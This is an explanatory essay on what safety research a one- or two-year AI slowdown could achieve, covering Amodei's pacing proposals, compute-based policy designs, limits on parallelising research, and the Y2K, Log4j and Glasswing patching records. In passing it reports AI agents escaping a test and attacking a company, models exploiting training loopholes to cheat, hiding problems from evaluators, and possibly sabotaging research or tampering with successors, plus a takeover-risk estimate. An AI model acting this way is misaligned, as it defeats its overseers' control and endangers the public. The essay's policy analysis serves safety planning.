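# What safety work could be done during a one or two year AI slowdown

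## The proposal to slow AI development for a year or two

An AI slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, improve. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A pause is a slowdown in which improvement stops entirely for a time. During 2026, senior people at these companies began to argue publicly for a milder option they call pacing, which means managing the rate of frontier progress, usually without a full stop. They worry that safety research (work that makes AI models less likely to cause harm) is falling behind capability research (work that makes models more powerful), and some think an extra year or two would let safety research catch up.

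An earlier proposal for a slowdown came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought this made little sense. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he explained why by asking, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, carrying out long tasks in the world on their own, and they could not deceive, cheat or mount cyberattacks to any significant degree. Safety researchers therefore had no models in which to study those failures. Amodei compares the exercise to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

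The objection applies only to research that needs a capable model to study. A government could have used six months in 2023 to draft laws, and a company could have used them to protect its data centres against theft, regardless of what models could do then. But Amodei's case, then and now, centres on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and the objection does have force there.

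By September 2026 he had changed his answer. Researchers, he wrote, could learn an almost endless amount from current models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He argued that if a slowdown gave developers even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

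Two developments persuaded Amodei. The first came in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The second was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models, which he says has drastically sped up progress since about that summer. He treats it as a spectrum. The mild end includes using models to write code for filtering data, which Anthropic has done for years. The far end is a model that builds its successor, which then builds its own, with no human intervening or understanding. Amodei thinks no model can do that yet, but that one may be able to soon.

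### What the time would be for

*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) discusses each of the four areas that Amodei says would benefit from a slower pace.

He calls one of them operational excellence, which covers monitoring what models do, sealing them into isolated test environments, and cleaning up training data and environments. A training environment is a practice task that rewards a model for success, and the model learns to cheat if the grading has a loophole. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) notes that Amodei traces Anthropic's recent incidents partly to imperfect filtering of such broken environments.

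The next area is alignment, in the practical sense of training models to behave well. Another is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces its outputs. Amodei compares it to an fMRI scan of an AI's brain. He concedes that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside models, but he estimates that a focused effort could improve that understanding a great deal in one to two years. The last area is testing and evaluation. Developers need a wider range of tests because more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding real problems.

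The main argument for a slowdown is that the interpretability work is estimated to take one to two years, while the danger from the botnet may be 6 to 12 months away.

The four areas involve very different kinds of work, though. Fixing a broken training environment is engineering, with a list of defects and a way to tell when each is fixed. Interpretability is a young science, and nobody knows how much of it would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as committed to the view that operational excellence and a moderate amount of caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but doubts that Anthropic's standard of care is anywhere near enough for later systems. Much of the disagreement over a one or two year slowdown is about whether careful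 execution would be enough. Someone who thinks the remaining danger comes mainly from sloppy work can expect a year of careful work to reduce it a great deal.

Ball makes a different complaint, that all four areas produce knowledge that stays inside the company. This is overstated, since her main example is a study that Anthropic itself published, about a model its researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. But she is right that the security documentation for Anthropic's coding tool, which users read before they decide how far to trust the model, did not mention the evasion techniques in that study.

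### What people have asked for and what they have done

About six weeks before Amodei's essay, on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) put the first day's total at 1,134 signatories, including Amodei. A copy of that day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 named and 267 anonymous entries. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

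The signatories noted that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to back joint work between countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary.

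The usual explanation for why companies that want to slow down need a government is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios put it in the title of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each loses ground if it slows down alone. How much a company or country can slow down without being overtaken depends on its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Among American frontier companies, the lead is rarely more than a few months.

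Amodei's September plan follows from that difficulty. Companies would first give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators can confirm what the companies are doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would require a waiver from antitrust law. Governments would also attempt an agreement with authoritarian states, especially China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

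At the end of November Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he outlined American legislation built on five principles:

- companies must assess the risks of their frontier models
- government agencies or licensed outside organisations must test and audit those models
- companies must admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of employees
- a speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement
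- the law must provide for pacing the frontier of AI

He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it can be built safely.

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would try a shorter version itself, waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. The company had also delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast body of data) by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained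 model) and to improve its alignment.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate how long such measures would delay two milestones: an AI that fully automates AI research and a later one that can do nearly all white-collar work. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, in force from January 2027, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if kept up throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks. The six-week postponement of pretraining would add only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. Even so, all the measures Anthropic had adopted by December 2026 add up to a delay of weeks. Slowing development by a year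 or two would require a much stronger measure, and Lifland holds that even a slowdown of that length would be too short.

### Four designs for a slowdown

The most detailed set of stronger measures is in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote in the week after the July letter. Its proposals largely concern compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. A company can use its compute to run finished models for customers, which brings in revenue; to do capability research, which includes training new models; or to do safety research, some of which needs a great deal of compute. A slowdown reduces the share used for capability research, and the proposals differ in where the rest goes.

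The group would begin with the crudest measure, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep for internal use. Regulators could enforce it by requiring companies to reserve all their compute for outside customers and leave idle any they don't need. Frontier training would stop, but some progress would continue, since staff could still find cheaper ways to run existing models and companies might stockpile training data before the pause began.

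This pause would also leave no compute for safety research, which limits how well the time could be used. Alignment researchers inside the companies could think and write, but they could not retrain a model to test a fix or run experiments on its internals. Outside researchers could buy access like any other customer and test how a model behaves. Security engineering, lawmaking and repairing vulnerable software would suffer less, because they depend more on people than on a laboratory's research chips. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve some compute for safety research even during a pause, but it hesitates because regulators would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and much real work mixes the two. The group therefore regards the customer-only pause as a stopgap.

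The proposal gets around that problem by setting minimum shares. Companies would have to spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. That leaves at most 5% for capability research. Regulators would not have to separate safety work from capability work themselves, because a company that counted capability work as safety research would pay the whole cost of results its competitors could use. A company could also donate the safety share of its compute to safety non-profits.

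If companies had to publish everything, they would keep their best production code out of the experiments, and researchers would learn less about the models that matter. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some redaction, and raise the share once the arrangement produced more safety progress than capability progress. It still assumes that some safety research would advance capabilities. In its modelling, a 25% safety share advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capability research, so a nominal 5% capability share is effectively 10%. Auditors would also have to stop companies from having training data made elsewhere and buying it back. This is the only one of the four designs that guarantees a quantity of safety research, and its publication rule would also meet part of Ball's complaint.

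A nine-month lag would target recursive self-improvement without changing how companies divide their compute. Companies could use AI models in AI research only if those models had finished training at least nine months earlier, a wait at least three times as long as the one Amodei proposes. The lag would slow progress a great deal once models contribute heavily to research, but little before then. The public would usually get a new model before the company could use it for research, which would give the rest of society time to respond. The lag would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. It would free no compute for safety work and could even hinder that work, because safety researchers would also lose the use of the most capable models. The group would like exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop them if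 companies abused them. It suggests choosing either the lag or the minimum shares, and possibly adding a safety share to the lag.

A cap on assessed risk is the group's ideal and the hardest design to run. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a ceiling. Suppose, as in the worked example, that going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that the cap could reduce this to around 40% without letting China get ahead. With three frontier companies, each would be allowed about 1% a month. If the months and companies are treated as independent, that gives a total risk of 42% (1 − 0.99^54).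 If the same transition took three years, the monthly allowance would have to fall by about half. For comparison, the American aviation regulator tolerates a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The cap stops only what assessors judge too dangerous, and it gives a company reason to spend money on safety where that lowers its score. The company might withdraw a model caught tampering with its successor, or choose a more expensive design whose reasoning people can read. Companies would also pressure the assessors, and the existing outside assessments that the group cites don't yet provide what the scheme needs. METR's, for example, gives no numerical estimate of risk. The group concedes another weakness, which bears directly on Amodei's question about the extra time. A company can meet a monthly ceiling with monitoring and restraint, so the cap may do little to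 encourage slow alignment research that produces results only years later.

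## What decides whether a task can be done faster

A slowdown gives safety researchers calendar time, meaning extra months before a dangerous model exists. A crash programme gives them unusual amounts of money and staff, and the authority to use them, to meet an urgent goal. Either can happen without the other. The customer-only pause, for instance, would add months but no compute for safety experiments, and a government could pay for a crash programme while AI development continued at full speed.

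Time achieves very little without resources. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of the penicillin mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939 (Grace, 2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI*). Hardly anyone worked on it in those eleven years. With some other tasks, extra staff cannot speed up the work. Pregnancy is the standard example, since it takes nine months however many women are involved. Such work is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before, so only an earlier start or a later deadline helps.

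Some safety tasks don't need a slowdown. If the work divides easily, a company or government could pay to finish it at today's pace of AI development. More money would do little to speed up other tasks, which need the extra time a slowdown would provide.

Crash programmes also have drawbacks. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) discusses the choices a government faces when it organises research in a crisis, including whether to set priorities from the top, whether to concentrate funding, and how to manage the disruption to other research. Setting priorities from the top can move a whole field quickly towards one goal, but alignment researchers disagree about what the goal should be, so the same authority could send most of them in the wrong direction.

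### Six tests

Six questions help to sort tasks that respond to a crash programme from tasks that need time or something else.

1. Do people know what they are aiming at? The programmers who repaired computers before the year 2000 knew what fault they were looking for. Engineers have no agreed specification for an aligned AI system, so a manager cannot simply break the job into work orders.
2. Can they check success quickly? A team that can test a repair in an hour can try hundreds of repairs in a month. A team whose safeguard shows its faults only after six months of use gets two tries a year. Checking alignment is harder still if a model can appear aligned while hiding a problem.
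3. Can they divide the work? A thousand people can inspect a thousand separate programs at once. They cannot do much for a proof in which every line depends on the last.
4. Are there waiting times that nobody can shorten? Even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, had to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond. AI experiments have waiting times too, because some computations need the results of earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but each experiment takes just as long unless the chips are faster.
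5. Do trained people and tools already exist? Wartime radar laboratories recruited physicists who had trained before the war. Where a field has few experts, money mostly moves them from one employer to another, and new ones take years to train.
6. Must outsiders act before the work counts? A software company may write a patch in a day, but the patch protects nobody until customers install it. In Grace's list of technologies held back by caution, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. More scientists could not have ended that wait. Someone with authority over the rules could have.

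Adding up the answers into a score makes little sense, because one slow step can largely determine when the whole task finishes. In project management, the critical path is the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. If a safeguard takes a month to design, a month to build and a year to get approved, the whole task takes fourteen months, and doubling the number of designers saves at most two weeks.

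### Amdahl's formula

Computer designers calculated this limit in the 1960s, when many hoped to build faster machines by linking processors together. Amdahl objected in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967) that about 40% of the instructions a computer carried out were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share in a specialised machine but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. The housekeeping alone would then limit the speedup to five to seven times, however many processors they added.

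The usual formula is:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a share s of a task is serial and someone multiplies the task's resources by n, the serial part takes as long as before and the rest takes 1/n as long. A task that would take 24 months with its present staff would then take 24 × (s + (1 − s)/n) months.

| Resources | A quarter is serial | Half is serial | Three quarters is serial |
|---|---|---|---|
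| Present level | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Twice as much | 15 months | 18 months | 21 months |
| Ten times as much | 7.8 months | 13.2 months | 18.6 months |
| Unlimited | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

Suppose dangerous models are a year away. With ten times the resources, the task that is a quarter serial would be ready four months early without a slowdown. The task that is three quarters serial would still need a slowdown of nearly seven months, and no amount of money could bring that below six. With no extra resources, either task would need a slowdown of a year.

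The formula assumes that the size of the job stays the same. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) argued that in practice it almost never does, because people with a larger machine usually give it larger problems. His group at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, ran three engineering and physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, so the formula gave a maximum speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 times. The group reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times because it had made the problems larger, and nearly all the added work fell in the part that the processors could share.

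A slowdown of fixed length is closer to Gustafson's case, because the question is how much safety work fits into the year. If a team spends three months designing a set of tests and nine months running them, ten times the staff could run up to ten times as many tests in the same nine months. The extra tests will probably catch more faults in a model, although the returns usually diminish. They won't help anyone repair a fault that nobody understands.

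### Adding staff to a late project

Unlike processors, people have to learn the job and then talk to one another. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, described the consequences in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

Brooks gives the example of a 12 person-month job scheduled to take three programmers four months. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager needs four and a half people and hires two more. One of the three experienced programmers spends the next month training the newcomers, so the team completes only two person-months of work, leaving seven for five people to do in the last month. The manager must also redivide the job among five people instead of three,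 which wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if the manager had hired nobody.

Coordination gets harder as a team grows. If everyone's part has to fit with everyone else's, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate. That is 3 pairs for three people, 45 for ten, and 4,950 for a hundred. Brooks also found that testing and debugging were the parts of a project that most had to be done in sequence. He allowed a sixth of the schedule for writing code and half for testing it, so hiring more people to write code speeds up only a small part of the project.

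Brooks himself called the law an outrageous oversimplification. It describes a project with little time left, where a month of training uses up half of what remains. A month matters much less in a two-year slowdown, but some skills take longer to learn. If a new alignment researcher needs a year to become useful, someone who starts training on the first day of a slowdown would contribute nothing if it lasts one year, and one year of work if it lasts two. To make good use of a slowdown, employers would have to begin hiring before it starts.

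In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied how team size affects productivity in 201 open-source software projects with 2 to 1,711 contributors. After allowing for how people worked together, they estimated that doubling a team reduces the average member's productivity by 22% to 30%, so the larger team still produces about 40% to 56% more in total. People were also much less productive in teams that spent more of their time editing one another's code.

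If the same loss applied at every doubling, ten times the staff would do only about three to four and a half times the work, and the 24-month task with a quarter of its work serial would take 10 to 12 months instead of 7.8. This estimate is rough at best, because the study counts changes to code regardless of their quality, and many contributors to open-source projects come and go as they please.

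Earlier studies disagreed about whether output grows faster or more slowly than team size. One group in Zurich found that it grew faster in 104 of 164 projects, and another found that it grew more slowly in all 58 of its projects. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) repeated both analyses and found that the methods of measurement mattered more than the second group's deliberate choice of larger projects, which had seemed to explain the disagreement. The first group, for example, had apparently discarded every result that failed a strict test of statistical significance, which removed the cases where team size made little difference.

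A much stricter rule of thumb, published in Communications of the ACM (2019), is that adding people can shorten a software project by at most 25% of its nominal schedule, the length that best balances cost and time. A 24-month project would still take at least 18 months, as if three quarters of the work were serial. But the nominal schedule already assumes a sensible number of staff, so a neglected project with two people on it could be sped up far more. Whether a crash programme helps therefore depends partly on how understaffed the work was to begin with.

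### Serial and parallel research

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, applied the distinction to AI safety in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Some researchers had argued that their work advanced AI capabilities but did good overall because it advanced alignment more. Soares replied that this was the wrong comparison, because their work might add a lot of research that many people could do in parallel while using up the years needed for serial research.

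He illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces of five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing it two years closer would make success impossible, even if all 900 years of parallel work got done in exchange.

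In this model, a single researcher would need 1,000 years, and forty perfectly organised researchers would need 25, as would forty thousand. The same project can therefore seem almost entirely divisible when the field is tiny and entirely serial when it is large. The model also implies that if powerful AI were 24 years away, a two-year slowdown would allow the project to be finished in time, while no number of extra researchers would. If powerful AI were 15 years away, a two-year slowdown would be too short.

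Soares thinks the alignment research that is easiest to split among many people is the close study of a particular AI's mind, provided researchers have good tools for looking inside it. Each person could then examine a different part. He thinks the hardest to split is theoretical work that depends on finding the right concepts. He compares it to Einstein's theory of general relativity, and doubts anyone could have produced that theory without years of concentrated thought. Research is generally easier to split the closer it is to observing how current systems behave.

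Readers of the post disagreed about how much of alignment is serial. One pointed out that Soares took all his examples from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime. Another replied that these examples were apt because alignment was still far from being a well-specified engineering problem. Large numbers of engineers could work on it in parallel only after someone had worked out how to do it in principle. Both readers could be right, since they describe different stages of the work.

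A third reader questioned whether a complete theory is necessary. A "craft" of alignment, meaning methods that work without anyone fully understanding why, might be good enough for AI systems within a certain range of ability. If so, aligning those systems would not require the 25-year pieces in Soares's model, and a year or two of well-funded engineering could achieve much more. This is probably the most important disagreement to consider when deciding what a short slowdown could do.

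Some research, such as interpretability, can be hard to classify as parallel or serial. Interpretability resembles the study of AI minds that Soares calls parallel, but another reply noted that some of it has to happen in order. Researchers must find a good way to interpret transformers, the type of network behind current language models, before many people can apply it. Amodei's estimate of one to two years is more believable if the field already has most of the methods it needs.

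*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* (2023) is about how alignment researchers could divide even the theoretical work that Soares calls serial. Where they cannot divide it, they may still be able to speed it up a little. Theorists who no longer have to raise money or manage staff have more hours to think each year, although the gain stops once they are thinking full time.

Extra researchers can also try different approaches at once. This helps when some approaches are much shorter than others and nobody knows which, because each additional researcher improves the chance that someone is on a short one. It would not help if every approach took 30 years. Amdahl's formula cannot capture this benefit because it requires someone to list the steps and identify which are serial, and researchers often learn what the steps were only after they have finished. Someone replying to Soares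 argued similarly that putting serial work first assumes somebody can recognise it and assign the right people to it, and that this knowledge may itself come from parallel research.

New tools can also reduce the serial share of a task. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over, and no number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many improvements at the same time. Trammell, an economist, calls such tools parallelization technology, a term that also covers methods of coordinating people. Developing them is itself research that takes time. A two-year crash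 programme might do well to spend much of its early money on simulators, shared test environments and similar tools, because the people it hires later could then work in parallel.

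## Repairing software: the Y2K effort and emergency patching

Repairing software in a hurry is a form of societal defence, meaning measures outside AI companies that limit the damage AI could do. Governments and companies have done it many times, so it has a better record to learn from than most safety work. AI models can now find many security flaws, and whoever finds a flaw can fix it or use it to break in. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, showed that frontier models could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security.

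The largest precedent is the effort to prepare computers for the year 2000, or Y2K. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive storage by leaving the century out of dates, so 1997 became 97. Many of their programs were still running in the 1990s and would read 00 as 1900. Some failed early, as in the late 1980s, when the British retailer Marks and Spencer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900.

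### How the Y2K repairs worked

*Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), from the US Congress's auditor, GAO, sets out the steps for federal agencies to take. It describes the problem as massive and complex, but not technically challenging.

Organisations began their Y2K work by listing every system they used, including lifts, telephone switches and heating controls that their computer departments had never managed. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) reports that one oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Martyn Thomas had led the international Y2K work of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years. He once addressed 60 IT directors from one large British group and found that none was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had typically changed private copies of the software without documenting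 the changes, and then left.

Managers then ranked the systems by importance. GAO told agencies to decide which were critical to their mission and had to be converted, which were important, and which could wait. It also told them to consider when each system would first fail, since that could happen before the new year. Some British credit card machines broke down in the last days of December 1999 because they checked dates four working days ahead.

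For each system that mattered, programmers chose between three remedies. They could expand every date to four digits, which was the most reliable remedy but expensive, because every connected system had to change too. They could keep two digits and add a rule to the program, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019. This was cheaper, but for some systems it only postponed the problem. Or they could replace the system. Many companies that did so added new features at the same time, ran late and cut their testing short.

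Testing usually began with a single program, moved on to groups of programs and then whole systems, and ended with a trial on live data. Testers could set a clock forward to 31 December 1999 and watch what happened at midnight. GAO wanted agencies to finish their repairs by mid-1998, which would leave about 18 months for testing and installation. Brooks's rule that testing takes half a software schedule would have led to a similar plan.

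Agencies also had to write contingency plans in case a repair failed or a partner sent them bad data. Such plans could be very simple. When computers at the Islamabad Stock Exchange misread the year as 1900, its members recorded their trades by hand.

Most organisations started late. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of IT managers but only 15% of senior managers were fully aware of the problem, and 8% of the organisations had done a full audit. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that auditors could not approve their accounts without proof that their critical systems would work. Thomas thinks such pressure got the attention of company boards. The US government appointed a coordinator, John Koskinen, in early 1998. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), he recalled that he may have been the only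 person willing to take the job.

At the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 main federal departments and agencies had finished assessing their systems, and the other half accounted for about 70% of the expected cost. By 31 March 1999, the government's target date, agencies reported that 92% of their mission-critical systems were ready. The main remaining tasks, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), were to test connected systems from end to end and to plan for failures. In mid-December, the White House budget office put readiness at 99.9%. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that a large bureaucracy did most of the work in about 19 months, well within a two-year slowdown.

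The repairs cost more than expected. The estimate for the federal government rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to more than $8 billion in 1999, when GAO reviewed the spending in testimony also titled *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, although Thomas warns that the evidence for them is poor.

### The dispute over whether Y2K repairs were necessary

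The public noticed very few failures on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that consultants had invented the danger. Their best evidence is that places that did much less also had few problems. In 1999 the United States spent about $195 on Y2K for each telephone line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. The number of telephone lines is a rough measure of how much a country depended on computers. The Australian economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare* (2005), argued that organisations could have left most systems alone and fixed the ones that failed.

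Thomas replies by listing faults that testers caught. In mid-1998, a Swedish nuclear plant set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did the same at a car factory in 1997, the security system let nobody in or out. The British defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. BP Exploration told its consultants that one error it found on its oil platforms justified its entire Y2K programme.

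He also attributes the late starters' luck to the early starters, who had paid for their repairs. Suppliers that corrected a product for one customer had corrected it for everyone. Specialist companies wrote tools that searched programs for two-digit years and fixed them automatically. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, it fell to a few cents. At five cents a line, repairing an accounting program of 300,000 lines would cost $15,000, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 at the 1996 price.

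Thomas sold Y2K services, so he had an interest in the danger being real. But he concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated it, and that systems depended on one another less than people had feared. Some of his evidence also supports the sceptics. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and about three of those (4%) had faults. Kraft still had reason to look, since a failure would have forced it to stop a production line and destroy any food it could not be sure was properly cooked.

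Both sides are probably right about different systems. Waiting for a failure is sensible if the failure is obvious and someone can reverse it quickly, and many of the faults that appeared in January 2000 needed only a restart. Waiting is dangerous if the system keeps running and produces wrong answers. A program used by nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's ages that month, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Nobody realised until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected babies. Waiting is also a poor choice for security flaws, because an attacker can use one without the owner noticing.

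### Log4j: writing a patch and installing it

A patch is a small change to a program that corrects a fault. It can take days to write and years to install everywhere, as organizations using the software component Log4j found.

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events. It had a flaw that let an attacker take control of a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. On 24 November 2021, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. Someone published a working attack on 9 December, and the volunteers released a fix within about a day. The fix was incomplete, and they released three more versions by 28 December.

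On 17 December the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an emergency directive. It gave civilian federal agencies six days to find every affected system that accepted data from the internet and then patch it, protect it in some other way or disconnect it.

Log4j was often harder to find than to fix, because many organisations had unknowingly installed it as part of another product. James Wetter and Nicky Ringland of Google, in *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021), found that more than 35,000 Java packages were affected, about 8% of the main public collection. Over 80% of these depended on Log4j through at least one other package. Each package in such a chain might have to wait for the one it depended on to be fixed, which made the work partly serial.

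The security company Tenable found that the share of machines with the flaw fell by about three quarters in ten months, from about 10% in December 2021 to 2.5% in October 2022. But 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine, and on 29% of vulnerable machines the flaw had come back after an earlier repair. A US government review board reported in July 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

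Even partial patching would reduce the size of the kind of botnet that Amodei fears, because building one takes many unpatched machines, though an attacker who wants to break into a particular organisation needs only one.

### Where the queue forms in 2026

The number of known flaws has since grown sharply, and AI accounts for much of the increase. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026).

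Project Glasswing offers the clearest view of what happens to a flaw after an AI model finds it. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source developers early use of its Mythos models for defence. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, meaning software whose code anyone can read and reuse, and publishes a running count of the results. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

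| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Critics often quote a lower number of fixes. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each flaw. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives his count of another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, while the 217 covers only entries whose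 status in the ledger is "fixed". It also notes that VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities. On either count, maintainers had patched at most 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Possible flaws first wait to be checked, and Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. At least 28,000 of them had neither been checked by a security firm nor been sent directly to a maintainer. Some confirmed flaws had not yet been reported either.

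Anthropic has tried to shorten this queue by sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who agree to take them, but that moves the checking to people who have even less time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had used his tools to analyse 34 by early November. Nineteen were not security flaws, six were minor, and nine still needed a decision. Claude also overrates severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of one set of flaws as critical or high, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

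Checking flaws carefully before reporting them seems to help. In Cornelißen's much smaller AI search, someone verifies each flaw and prepares a demonstration before contacting the maintainer. The search has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. It is too small to prove much, and Cornelißen has an interest in promoting it, but the gap between 80% and 12% is large.

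Maintainers are the next constraint. In May, Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, reproduced earlier figures from Anthropic, which showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Maintainers therefore patched another 532 flaws in a little over five months, or about 100 a month, while Anthropic reported about 650 more a month. If Anthropic reported nothing more, maintainers would still need nearly four years at that rate to patch the other 4,458. Some of those reports are surely false alarms, which would shorten the queue, but many more possible flaws are waiting behind them.

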